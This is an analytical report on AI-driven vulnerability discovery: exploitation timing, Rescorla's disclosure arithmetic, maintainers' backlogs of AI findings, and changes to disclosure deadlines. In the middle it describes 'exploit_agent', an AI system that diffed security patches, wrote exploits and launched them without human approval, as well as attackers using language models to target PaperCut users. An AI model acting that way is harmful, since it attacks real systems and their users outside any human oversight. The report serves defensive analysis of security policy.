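
### Are attacks coming sooner?

Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That sounds as if attackers became a third faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the underlying numbers, which tell a more complicated story:

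| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws attacked by the end of the first month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell largely because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were very old. If the 2025 list had the same share of old flaws as the 2026 list, its median would probably have been 80 days or less. A surge of new records also lowers the median, even if attackers don't change their habits, because it gives them more new flaws to choose from.

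Attacks in the month after publication rose to 75 in six months, from an average of 40 per half-year in 2025. Garrity reports that the number of CVE records grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, which would account for a rise to about 58. The rest of the increase could be chance, or attackers may be getting better at turning published fixes into attacks.

Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its inclusion in CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The median for VulnCheck's list is much longer because that list includes many more old and obscure flaws.

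Attackers' use of flaws may also have changed since June. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, according to Help Net Security, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was available. If attacks are independent, the jump is too big to be ordinary month-to-month variation, but one month doesn't establish a trend.

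### Does finding flaws make software safer?

The exploitation figures are relevant to an older dispute. One side argues that the flaws already existed, so finding and fixing them can only leave fewer for attackers. Garrity leans this way. He thinks that, for now, giving defenders the best models will probably help them more than it helps attackers, and that the risk has been "real but modest". The other side argues that attackers can run the same cheap search and find mostly the same flaws, and that every published patch points them to a flaw they might never have found.

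Google has found evidence of both dangers. Its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI, which the company identified in May. The attacker had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first.

In November, Google described exploit_agent, a system it had discovered on a server left open to the internet. The system compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a security fix, worked out which flaw the fix had repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it, all without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims, so somebody had broken into real systems, though not necessarily with the AI alone.

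According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google says AI helps attackers more with patched flaws than with unknown ones. A model has to search the whole program to find an unknown flaw, but a patch narrows the search to the lines that changed. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit a patched flaw with a much weaker model than the one that discovered it. In August, attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations that used the print-management software PaperCut, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

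### Rescorla's calculation

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla turned the dispute into arithmetic. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considers a well-meaning researcher who has found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a patch, and also to attacks on people who haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks P, for public. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is some probability r that an attacker will find the flaw independently. That attacker will use it secretly, at a cost of S, until someone notices and publishes it, and then the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if:

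r × (S + P) > P, or equivalently r > P ÷ (S + P)

Suppose the public attacks would cost $8 million and the secret ones $2 million. Reporting the flaw is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 80%. If people installed patches quickly enough to cut the cost of the public attacks to $1 million, the threshold would drop to 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 33%.

Rescorla argued that r was probably small. If people were steadily using up a program's stock of flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. He looked for such a decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and in 1,391 flaws from a public database. He found no clear trend in any of the four systems. Even when he ignored biases that exaggerated the decline, the flaws had a half-life of about 2.5 years. The stock therefore seemed so large that an attacker was unlikely to rediscover a given flaw.

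Rescorla argued that it would be better to suffer the attacks later, even if someone would eventually find every flaw. If people value next year's losses 3% less than this year's, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if the period of secret attacks would add more than about 12% to the total losses. If they value next year's losses 12% less, it would have to add more than about 52%.

### The replies

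One early reply, Whelan (2004) in *RE*, disputed the test itself. It compared fixing flaws to bailing out a leaking ship. The water level may not fall, but the ship would sink if everyone stopped bailing. The comparison works if new flaws keep arriving, as they do in software under development. But Rescorla had studied specific, unchanging versions of each program, which should not have gained new flaws.

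Others questioned Rescorla's costs and probabilities. In a mailing-list thread with the same title as his paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, one critic pointed out that a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, could make the secret phase far more costly than he assumed. Another participant said that different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

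In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) found that 14 of 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. At that rate (r = 1/13), Rescorla's condition holds only if the secret attacks do more than 12 times as much damage as the public ones. But Ozment could count only rediscoveries made while Microsoft was still preparing a patch, so the chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole lifetime must have been higher.

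Later studies also found that the stock of flaws shrinks. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 were present at the start of the seven-and-a-half-year study, and people reported them less often as time passed. The decline was slow, and the median flaw survived at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable, although newer programmers didn't necessarily write safer code.

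A weakness of all these studies is that nobody knew how hard people were looking for flaws. A drop in reports could mean that few flaws remained or that researchers had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing Mozilla's flaws rose and fell with the number of fixes. AI developers can now measure search effort better because they know exactly how many times they searched each program and what the searches cost.

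### How AI changes the terms

Making flaws easier to find affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. Rediscovery has probably become more common, which raises r and strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws. If a flaw would otherwise stay hidden for only a few months, delay has almost no benefit. But tools like exploit_agent raise P, the damage from attacks after publication, which weakens the case unless people install patches faster.

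Rescorla allowed for two exceptions that now matter. He thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, since his argument was mainly about people publishing one more flaw of a familiar kind. He also noted that the calculation changes if a maker can fix a flaw without revealing it. Cloud providers come close to this when they repair their own systems, because outsiders have no patch to study, whereas anyone can read the changes to an open-source project. When AI finds a flaw in a cloud service, the gain is therefore much clearer than when it finds the same flaw in an open-source library that thousands of companies have to update.

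If discovery lowers risk, zero-day attacks should become rarer in heavily searched programs such as Firefox than in comparable programs searched less thoroughly. Repeated searches of unchanged code should find fewer flaws for the same effort. The number of exploited flaws should stay roughly level as the number of records grows. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 fit this last prediction fairly well, with 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous half-year and 45% more records.

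If discovery raises risk, the number of exploited flaws should eventually climb with the number of records, and most of the increase should come from attacks that begin shortly after a patch. The increase in attacks in the first month after publication is a hint of this. Patches can't have prompted the 22 zero-day exploits in August, because those attacks began before any patch existed. They are evidence that attackers have other ways of finding flaws, which makes it more valuable for defenders to find those flaws first.

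The most direct evidence would be the date of the first attack on each AI-found flaw that attackers have used. If an attack came before the AI's report, the attackers already knew about the flaw, and the report helped stop them from using it. If the first attack came days after the patch, the patch may have revealed the flaw to them. VulnCheck tracks such dates and could publish them for the 14 flaws in its July report and the two in its November one.

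## The work of checking reports and the capacity it needs

Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if somebody checks the report and acts on it. AI models now do much of the searching, but people still make most of the decisions afterwards, and few people know any given program well. Anthropic says human checking is what limits how quickly it can report the flaws its models find.

### What one report takes

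At first, only the reporter and the project's security team can see a security report to curl. Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder* describes the team as seven experienced maintainers, who begin assessing a claim as soon as it arrives. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) lists the work that follows: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug entered the code, and writing a public advisory. The team also has to discuss all of this with the reporter.

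In his October slides, Stenberg puts the time at "hours to days per issue". He doesn't break this down by step, but he says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem, so assessment probably takes most of the time. Better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can often dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist by searching the code for it, but for a detailed report of a genuine crash, the maintainer has to work out who could cause the crash and what they would gain. A working exploit largely shows both.

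The slides also quote a much lower figure from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, or about $72 an hour. Checking would cost roughly 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

Half an hour may be realistic for a first look. Curl's team gave verdicts on 34 of the 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner within four days of receiving them, though it later changed at least one verdict.

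### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a team can check one report a day on average. If reports arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check:

Average time = 1 ÷ (checks per day − arrivals per day)

With 0.5 arrivals a day, the average is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or two days. With 0.8 arrivals a day it is five days, and with 0.95 it is 20. Above one a day, the formula no longer applies because the team never catches up. At 1.1 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about 36 reports a year, and a new report waits about one day for each report ahead of it.

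A team that copes easily with one load of reports can fall permanently behind when that load doubles. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. He typically works 50 hours a week, and he was spending almost all his working days on these reports. He worried less about any single report than about a list of possible security problems that the team no longer controlled.

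Anthropic's queue is far longer. Garrity recorded the number of candidates after the August update, which gives a third point between the dashboards of May and November:

| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 21,145 | 31,590 |

Over the whole 164 days, the average rates were:

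New candidates = (37,966 − 23,019) ÷ 164 ≈ 91 a day

Reviews = (6,376 − 1,900) ÷ 164 ≈ 27 a day

At that pace, the firms would need about 3.2 years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if the models found nothing more. If new candidates keep arriving at 91 a day, the backlog will grow by 64 a day. The firms would have to review more than three times as fast to stop it growing.

These averages combine two very different periods. Until late August the firms kept up, with about 33 new candidates and 32 reviews a day, and the backlog grew by only 26 findings in three months. Over the next 68 days, about 174 new candidates arrived each day, while daily reviews fell to 20. At that slower pace, the November backlog would take 4.3 years to review.

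Anthropic hasn't explained the change. The May total covered only Mythos Preview, but the text that Garrity quoted after the August update already mentioned other Claude models, so the wider scope probably doesn't explain the autumn jump. Newer models or more scanning could easily produce that many candidates. The firms may have slowed down because they spent more time on each finding, or because Anthropic sent more findings straight to maintainers.

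By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 unreviewed findings directly to maintainers, which left 28,365 that had gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer. It had sent about 13 a day since May. At that rate, and with 27 reviews a day, Anthropic could clear its backlog in just under two years, again assuming no new findings. But maintainers would have to check about a third of the backlog themselves.

The 3,225 figure also understates how many reports maintainers have received. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly. The total then fell because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had already received those reports, perhaps 1,700 of them, and may well have spent time on them.

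After the firms confirm a finding, it enters a second queue to be reported to maintainers. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862, leaving 4,147 unreported, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these are duplicates that don't need reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard that it is holding back many confirmed bugs because its capacity is limited. Since May the firms have confirmed about 26 findings a day, while Anthropic has reported fewer than nine a day. Hiring more reviewers would therefore mostly lengthen the second queue unless reporting also sped up. Faster reporting might overwhelm maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic by May to slow down.

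### How many people the backlog needs

The dashboard doesn't show how long a review takes, so any staffing estimate has to assume a time. The table uses Contrast Security's half hour, then four hours and two eight-hour days to represent Stenberg's "hours to days". It also assumes that one person spends 1,600 hours a year on reviews.

| Hours per report | People needed for the current 27 reviews a day | People needed to match 91 new candidates a day | Staff-years to review the 31,590 |
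|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 83 | 79 |
| 16 | 100 | 333 | 316 |

For example, 31,590 reports at four hours each come to 126,360 hours, and dividing by 1,600 gives 79 staff-years.

The time per report affects the estimate far more than anything else. Raising it from half an hour to two days multiplies the estimate by 32. Leaving out the findings that Anthropic has sent directly to maintainers lowers the estimate by only 10%. If 22.5% of the backlog were duplicates, as in Anthropic's ledger, and reviewers could recognise them instantly, the estimate would fall by less than a quarter.

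The next most important choice is which findings to check. In May, the model had rated about 21% of the unreviewed findings high or critical. If that share still holds, about 6,700 findings have those ratings, and checking only them at four hours each would take 17 staff-years, compared with 79 for checking everything. But this would leave unchecked the minor flaws that attackers can combine and any serious flaws the model has underrated.

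At $72 an hour, checking the full backlog would cost about $9 million if each report takes four hours, or $36 million if each takes 16. Specialist firms may charge much more per hour. Anthropic presumably knows how many hours its six firms have billed, and publishing the average number of hours per report would narrow this estimate more than any other figure it could release.

A large AI company can afford 79 staff-years, but reviewers need to understand the software, and the people who know it best are often volunteers with other things to do. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. At four hours a report, that is about 30 hours of assessment per project, on top of reports from everyone else. The reports are also spread very unevenly, with some projects getting dozens at once.

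### What projects did when they ran out of time

Curl started a bounty for vulnerability reports in 2019. By the time it ended on 31 January 2026, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the cost of just over $100,000. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of reports in earlier years turned out to be vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. Many reports described flaws that an AI had invented.

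Stenberg hoped that removing the money would remove the reason to send invented reports. They did largely disappear, but other changes around the same time make it hard to credit the decision alone. AI models were improving quickly that spring, and curl had moved its reporting to GitHub and then, after a month, back to the bug bounty platform HackerOne. In HackerOne's data, the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year, which suggests that money wasn't the whole problem.

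The workload grew anyway. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, says 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities after the return to HackerOne. The number of reports doubled and the confirmed share at least tripled, so there were at least six times as many vulnerabilities to patch and announce.

Curl accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg received one by email and ignored it. The maintainers went on holiday or caught up on neglected features and documentation, and Stenberg described the break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Curl issues its own CVE numbers, and the CVE Program had warned him that its rules required a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. He replied that the body supervising curl could assign a number in an emergency, but it never had to.

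A pause like this gives people a rest but doesn't necessarily reduce their work. At more than one report a day, a normal July would have brought at least 31, and Stenberg expected some of the delayed ones to arrive in August, with more duplicates among them. Any flaw that someone would have reported in July also stayed open for longer, which left curl's users exposed. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had benefited but didn't yet know. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no company signed a new support contract to get that protection.

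In March, Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program began asking for better proof, such as a demonstration using Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The stricter rules evidently didn't reduce the load enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through the programme. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the decision to a flood of AI submissions.

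Google called the vast majority of the automated submissions invalid in a notice quoted in ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). Curl's experience in the same months was very different. One possible reason is that Google was still offering rewards, which give people a reason to submit reports that are unlikely to be right. Google continues to accept reports of supply-chain problems, such as a stolen account that could let an attacker alter the software, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

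The Internet Bug Bounty has also paused its payments. HackerOne explained that AI had shifted the balance between the flaws people find in open-source software and the flaws projects can fix, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, which relied on the fund, still accepts reports, so its volunteers have the same checking to do, but it no longer pays researchers who find real flaws.

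### Stricter rules for reporters

GitHub kept its bounty, but in May it began requiring a complete report to include a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete effect on security, Help Net Security reports. GitHub closes reports in categories it has already excluded, which can lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne.

These rules make the reporter do some of the checking. That seems fair, since an AI can write a long report in minutes and running a demonstration is much quicker than disproving a theory. Google has made a similar change in its other bounty programmes. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes new rules that favour short reports with little more than an input that triggers the bug. Google now has its own tools to explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it has less need for long write-ups.

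But some real flaws are hard to demonstrate, especially those that depend on who should have access to what. Reputation scores don't help much with new reporters, who may be careless users of AI tools or talented beginners. Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings couldn't keep enough bad reports out of curl's bounty. He also rejected charging a small fee for each report, partly because refunds and international payments would create more work, and partly because some people with real flaws to report wouldn't pay.

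Bad reports also hurt good researchers when they fill the queue. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take much longer to review legitimate findings. He said he could no longer see himself sending his best work to certain programmes that treated him like a stranger after a decade of contributions.

### Letting software do the checking

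An automatic filter can save a lot of time, but how much depends on what share of the incoming reports are valid. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of valid reports and removes 90% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 reports like those that curl received in 2025, about 50 would be valid. The filter would pass on roughly 48 of them, along with 95 invalid ones. The maintainers would have 143 reports to read instead of 1,000, but they would miss two or three vulnerabilities.

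Of 1,000 findings like those Anthropic's firms have reviewed, about 940 would be real bugs. The same filter would keep 893 of those and six false alarms, so it would save only 101 checks and discard 47 real bugs. The unreviewed backlog may contain a higher share of false alarms, but if most of it is real, a better test for false alarms can't clear it.

A filter that separated vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs would save maintainers more time, but models are still poor at this, as the rejection of 40 of the scanner's 45 reports to curl suggests. They also make mistakes in prioritizing flaws for review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes the company Echo's analysis of 27 flaws that had received CVE numbers by May. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and maintainer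 review. In all, 13 of the 27 ratings were too high and one was too low.

One of the eight was in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks for other programs. The model reported that an attacker could take control of other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, near the bottom of the scale, because the attacker would already need to have a privileged internal credential. Anyone working through the findings in the model's order would have started with a problem that could wait. When software makes these decisions, users bear the risk of its mistakes, and reporters may never learn that no person read their report.

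### Reports that carry a patch

Torvalds has asked people who find Linux bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch before they send a report. That makes the reporter do more work, and a good patch can also help the maintainer find the cause.

AI-written patches aren't yet reliable enough to save much checking, though. In August, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password tested patches that AI had written for security flaws. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026), the results were:

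| Result of the patch | Share |
|---|---|
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw without other effects | 26% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Introduced a new security problem | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added further ways to exploit it | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the second and third groups were also fragile or didn't fully fix the underlying problem. The models did much better when the researchers gave them more background about the program. A project's maintainers could supply that background more easily than an outsider.

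A maintainer who accepts a patch without checking it could leave users exposed while telling them they are safe. Checking a patch properly takes time, and curl's experience suggests that writing the fix was never what took the most time. Patches should help most in projects where fixes are hard to write.

### Paying for people's time

Money can buy more checking if it reaches people who know the code. In March, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, ITPro reports. At $72 an hour, the whole sum would buy about 109 staff-years. If each report took four hours, that would be enough to check about 16 months of Anthropic's new candidates, assuming they kept arriving at the average rate since May. The initiatives also have other work to do, so only a much smaller sum will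 be available for checking reports.

In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund, paid in credits for using its models. This followed an earlier $4 million, which SecurityWeek also mentions. Grants can go towards patching flaws, automating scans and repairs, or redesigning software to prevent whole classes of attack. But TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that "credits are not maintainers", and a project still needs somebody to run the model and judge its output. Credits also cost Anthropic less than their list price if it would otherwise have spare computing capacity.

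Stenberg would prefer companies that use curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could employ more developers. A few do, but most can use curl without paying, and he doesn't expect that to change. Because so many companies use curl, each has a reason to let the others pay.

### OSS Scanner and the move to unreviewed reports

OSS Scanner leaves all the checking to maintainers, which avoids the shortage of reviewers that Anthropic cited when it launched the service. This can reduce the total work. Suppose a model produces 100 findings, of which 94 are real. With an outside review, a firm checks all 100 and the maintainers then check the 94 it passes on, for a total of 194 checks. Without the firm, the maintainers check all 100 themselves, so the total falls by almost half and they do only six more checks than before. Maintainers may also be faster than the firm, because they know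 the code and what it is supposed to protect.

The bigger change for maintainers is the volume of reports. Without an outside review to limit how many reach them, they can receive everything at once, as curl did when 68 findings arrived in one email. At four hours each, the 45 that the scanner called vulnerabilities would have taken 180 hours to assess, or 36 hours for each of the five that curl accepted. At half an hour each, they would have taken four and a half hours per accepted vulnerability, and the team would also have found 36 ordinary bugs to fix. Whether the service is worthwhile for a project therefore depends heavily on how quickly its maintainers can assess a report and how much they value the minor repairs.

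Anthropic has tried to limit the burden on maintainers. It accepts established projects that matter to many users, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity. Help Net Security notes that unreviewed reports have no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later confirms a finding. A project that falls behind can pause the reports or go back to receiving only those from the standard process.

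Infosecurity Magazine quotes Garrity's objection that the burden is shifting onto the maintainers whom Project Glasswing promised to help. He is right that maintainers who receive unchecked reports do work similar to what Anthropic pays outside firms to do. But projects get these reports only if they ask for them, and some maintainers would rather judge a raw finding today than wait years for a firm to check it. Projects with too few people to sign up stay in the slower queue, though they may have the most flaws left to find.

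## Disclosure and patching at high volume

Confirming a flaw doesn't protect users until somebody writes and releases a fix and they install it. In the badge program, the finder might report the missing length check on day 0 and get a reply the next day. On day 20 the maintainer releases a corrected version and an advisory, which describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Some offices got the program from a Linux distributor, which packages other people's software. If the distributor ships an older version, it has to adapt the fix to that version and rebuild the package, perhaps by day 30. An office that tests updates before installing them might install the fix on day 60. Attackers can use the flaw there for all 60 days, and from day 20 they can find it by comparing the old code with the new.

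### Deadlines and pacing

Most finders set a date on which they will publish a flaw, because some makers would otherwise take years to fix it. One of the best-known rules was the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The policy gave makers 90 days to release a patch. If they met that deadline, the team published the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. If they missed it, the team normally published on day 90.

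Anthropic also adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline, but with a wait of about 45 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. In June, Garrity called the policy contradictory because, in another passage, Anthropic committed to releasing details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first. The two passages are compatible if "details" here means only a brief notice, but the policy doesn't specify this.

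Google Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026, as Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) report.

| Policy | Deadline if there is no patch | Full details if there is a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
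| Project Zero, now | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | 90 days | About 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | 30 days (high or critical), 45 days (others) | 30 days after the patch |

Project Zero's current rule is harsher on slow makers and easier on quick ones. If a maker releases a patch on day 83, its users have a week before details of the flaw come out, instead of 30 days. If it releases the patch on day 47, they have 43 days.

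Both organisations argue that someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Project Zero also has a practical reason, because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with makers over whether each one counts as fixed. The makers it consulted warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, and they feared having to fix the flaws Project Zero reports before more serious ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

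Project Zero sets one deadline for all its reports because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is reasonable, but severity does affect how much harm attackers can do, so there is also a case for Anthropic's approach of making maintainers fix the worst flaws first. But under that approach, the worst flaws are also the first to become public when maintainers can't keep up.

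Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days. This could happen often, because maintainers tend to give lower ratings than Claude. According to Garrity, among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

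Anthropic also paces its reports. Before sending a project many findings, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a rate they can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt. Pacing matters more when the deadline is shorter. Maintainers who can fix two flaws a week can clear about 26 in 90 days, but only eight or nine in 30. With a 30-day deadline, Anthropic would have to send such a project much smaller batches, grant extensions, or publish unfixed flaws.

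The deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so pacing the reports also makes some flaws wait longer in Anthropic's queue with no deadline. Someone else could find those flaws just as easily while they wait.

Several developers could also overload a project together, even if each one paces its reports carefully. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a single disclosure process, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A shared team could spot duplicates and spread out the reports if finders send them through it.

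### Reported, acknowledged and patched

According to Anthropic's dashboard, the company had sent maintainers 5,087 findings from its open-source scan by 2 November. It had sent 3,225 of them without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 (71%) and released fixes for 629 (12%).

"Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer responded, not that they agreed with the report or started on a fix. Anthropic counts a fix even if the maintainer never replied, so some of the 629 fixed flaws may not be among the 3,635 acknowledged ones.

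Maintainers who reply tend to do so quickly, but the steps after that take longer. Tuskira studied the spring reports and found a median reply time of about five hours among those who replied, according to Help Net Security.

The 629 fixes are only for flaws found in Anthropic's own scan. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher. The dashboard doesn't track those flaws, so it can't show how many the partners have fixed.

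### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

A week after the dashboard update, VulnCheck reported that maintainers had fixed just 217 of the 37,966 findings, and called this a "staggering failure". VulnCheck's figure is the number of entries marked as fixed in the update's public ledger. The 629 comes from a different part of the same update, where Anthropic keeps a running total of reported findings that maintainers have since patched.

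| Anthropic update | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 97 | 27 |
| 26 August | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

Part of the gap comes from the delay between patching a flaw and disclosing it. The ledger doesn't show a finding's project or type until its disclosure window closes, yet Garrity could match all 202 of September's fixed findings to named projects. This suggests that an entry is marked as fixed only once Anthropic reveals it. A flaw patched in October would then count towards the 629 immediately, but towards the 217 only weeks later.

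The 45-day delay can't explain the whole gap. Maintainers had patched 421 findings by 26 August, so the delay had ended for all of them by 10 October. If the delay were the only cause, the ledger would have shown at least 421 fixed findings by 2 November. At least 204 are missing from the ledger for some other reason.

Anthropic may have extended the wait for some flaws, which its policy allows when a patch is hard to install. Some fixed entries may now appear as duplicates or withdrawn. VulnCheck also noticed an apparent bug in the ledger that inflates the number of entries marked "disclosed", and some of those may actually be fixed. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the current ledger status of each of the 629.

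Until then, 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, and 217 is closer to the number of repairs that outsiders can inspect. The 629 could be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone. The 217 is particularly misleading as a measure of progress, because it rose by only 15 between the August and November updates, while the dashboard's total rose by 208.

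The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but Anthropic had not reported most of those to maintainers. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported findings gives 12.4%.

### Comparing reports of the same age

Even 12.4% says little about how well maintainers are coping, because it mixes reports from last spring with reports from last week. Suppose maintainers always fix 10% of reports within a month, 20% within two months and 30% within three, and that a finder sends more reports each month. At the end of March, the totals would be:

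| Reports sent at the start of | Number | Fixed by the end of March |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| February | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| March | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

The overall share patched is 14%, less than half the share that maintainers patch within three months. If the finder had sent the same 1,000 reports evenly over the three months, the overall share would have been 20%, with maintainers working at the same speed.

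Comparing reports of the same age removes this effect. In the example, maintainers fixed 10% of each month's reports within a month. If they were falling behind, that share would be lower for the March reports than for the January ones.

Schneier was puzzled in June that almost none of the flaws Anthropic had reported had been patched. Maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, but they had had at most about nine weeks to fix any of them. Tuskira's warning that flaws were arriving 16.5 times as fast as maintainers fixed them has the same weakness, since 1,596 ÷ 97 is about 16.5. From 22 May to 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and made 3.2 known fixes a day, a ratio of 6.6 to one. They were fixing flaws about twice as fast as in the spring.

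Anthropic's own figure understates how long severe flaws take to patch. In its May update, quoted on the link blog skybrian, the company wrote that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported, and an average based on those 75 leaves out every flaw that was taking longer. Statisticians handle this by treating the time since an unpatched flaw was reported as the minimum time it will take to patch.

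The published totals allow only a rough estimate of the share patched among reports of the same age. By 2 November, the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May were all at least 164 days old, and maintainers had fixed an estimated 97 to 629 of them, or 6% to 39%. The low figure assumes that no patch made after 22 May was for one of these findings, and the high figure assumes that every one was. The true share could be slightly above 39% because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

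So at least about 60% of the oldest reports probably had no known patch after more than five months. Many may have been ordinary bugs or false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without an outside review. But some were severe flaws past the 90-day deadline. Anthropic has given maintainers another 30 days for those, and ITHome's *AI 找漏洞太快* (2026) reports that on 1 January 2027 Anthropic will start publishing the ones still unfixed.

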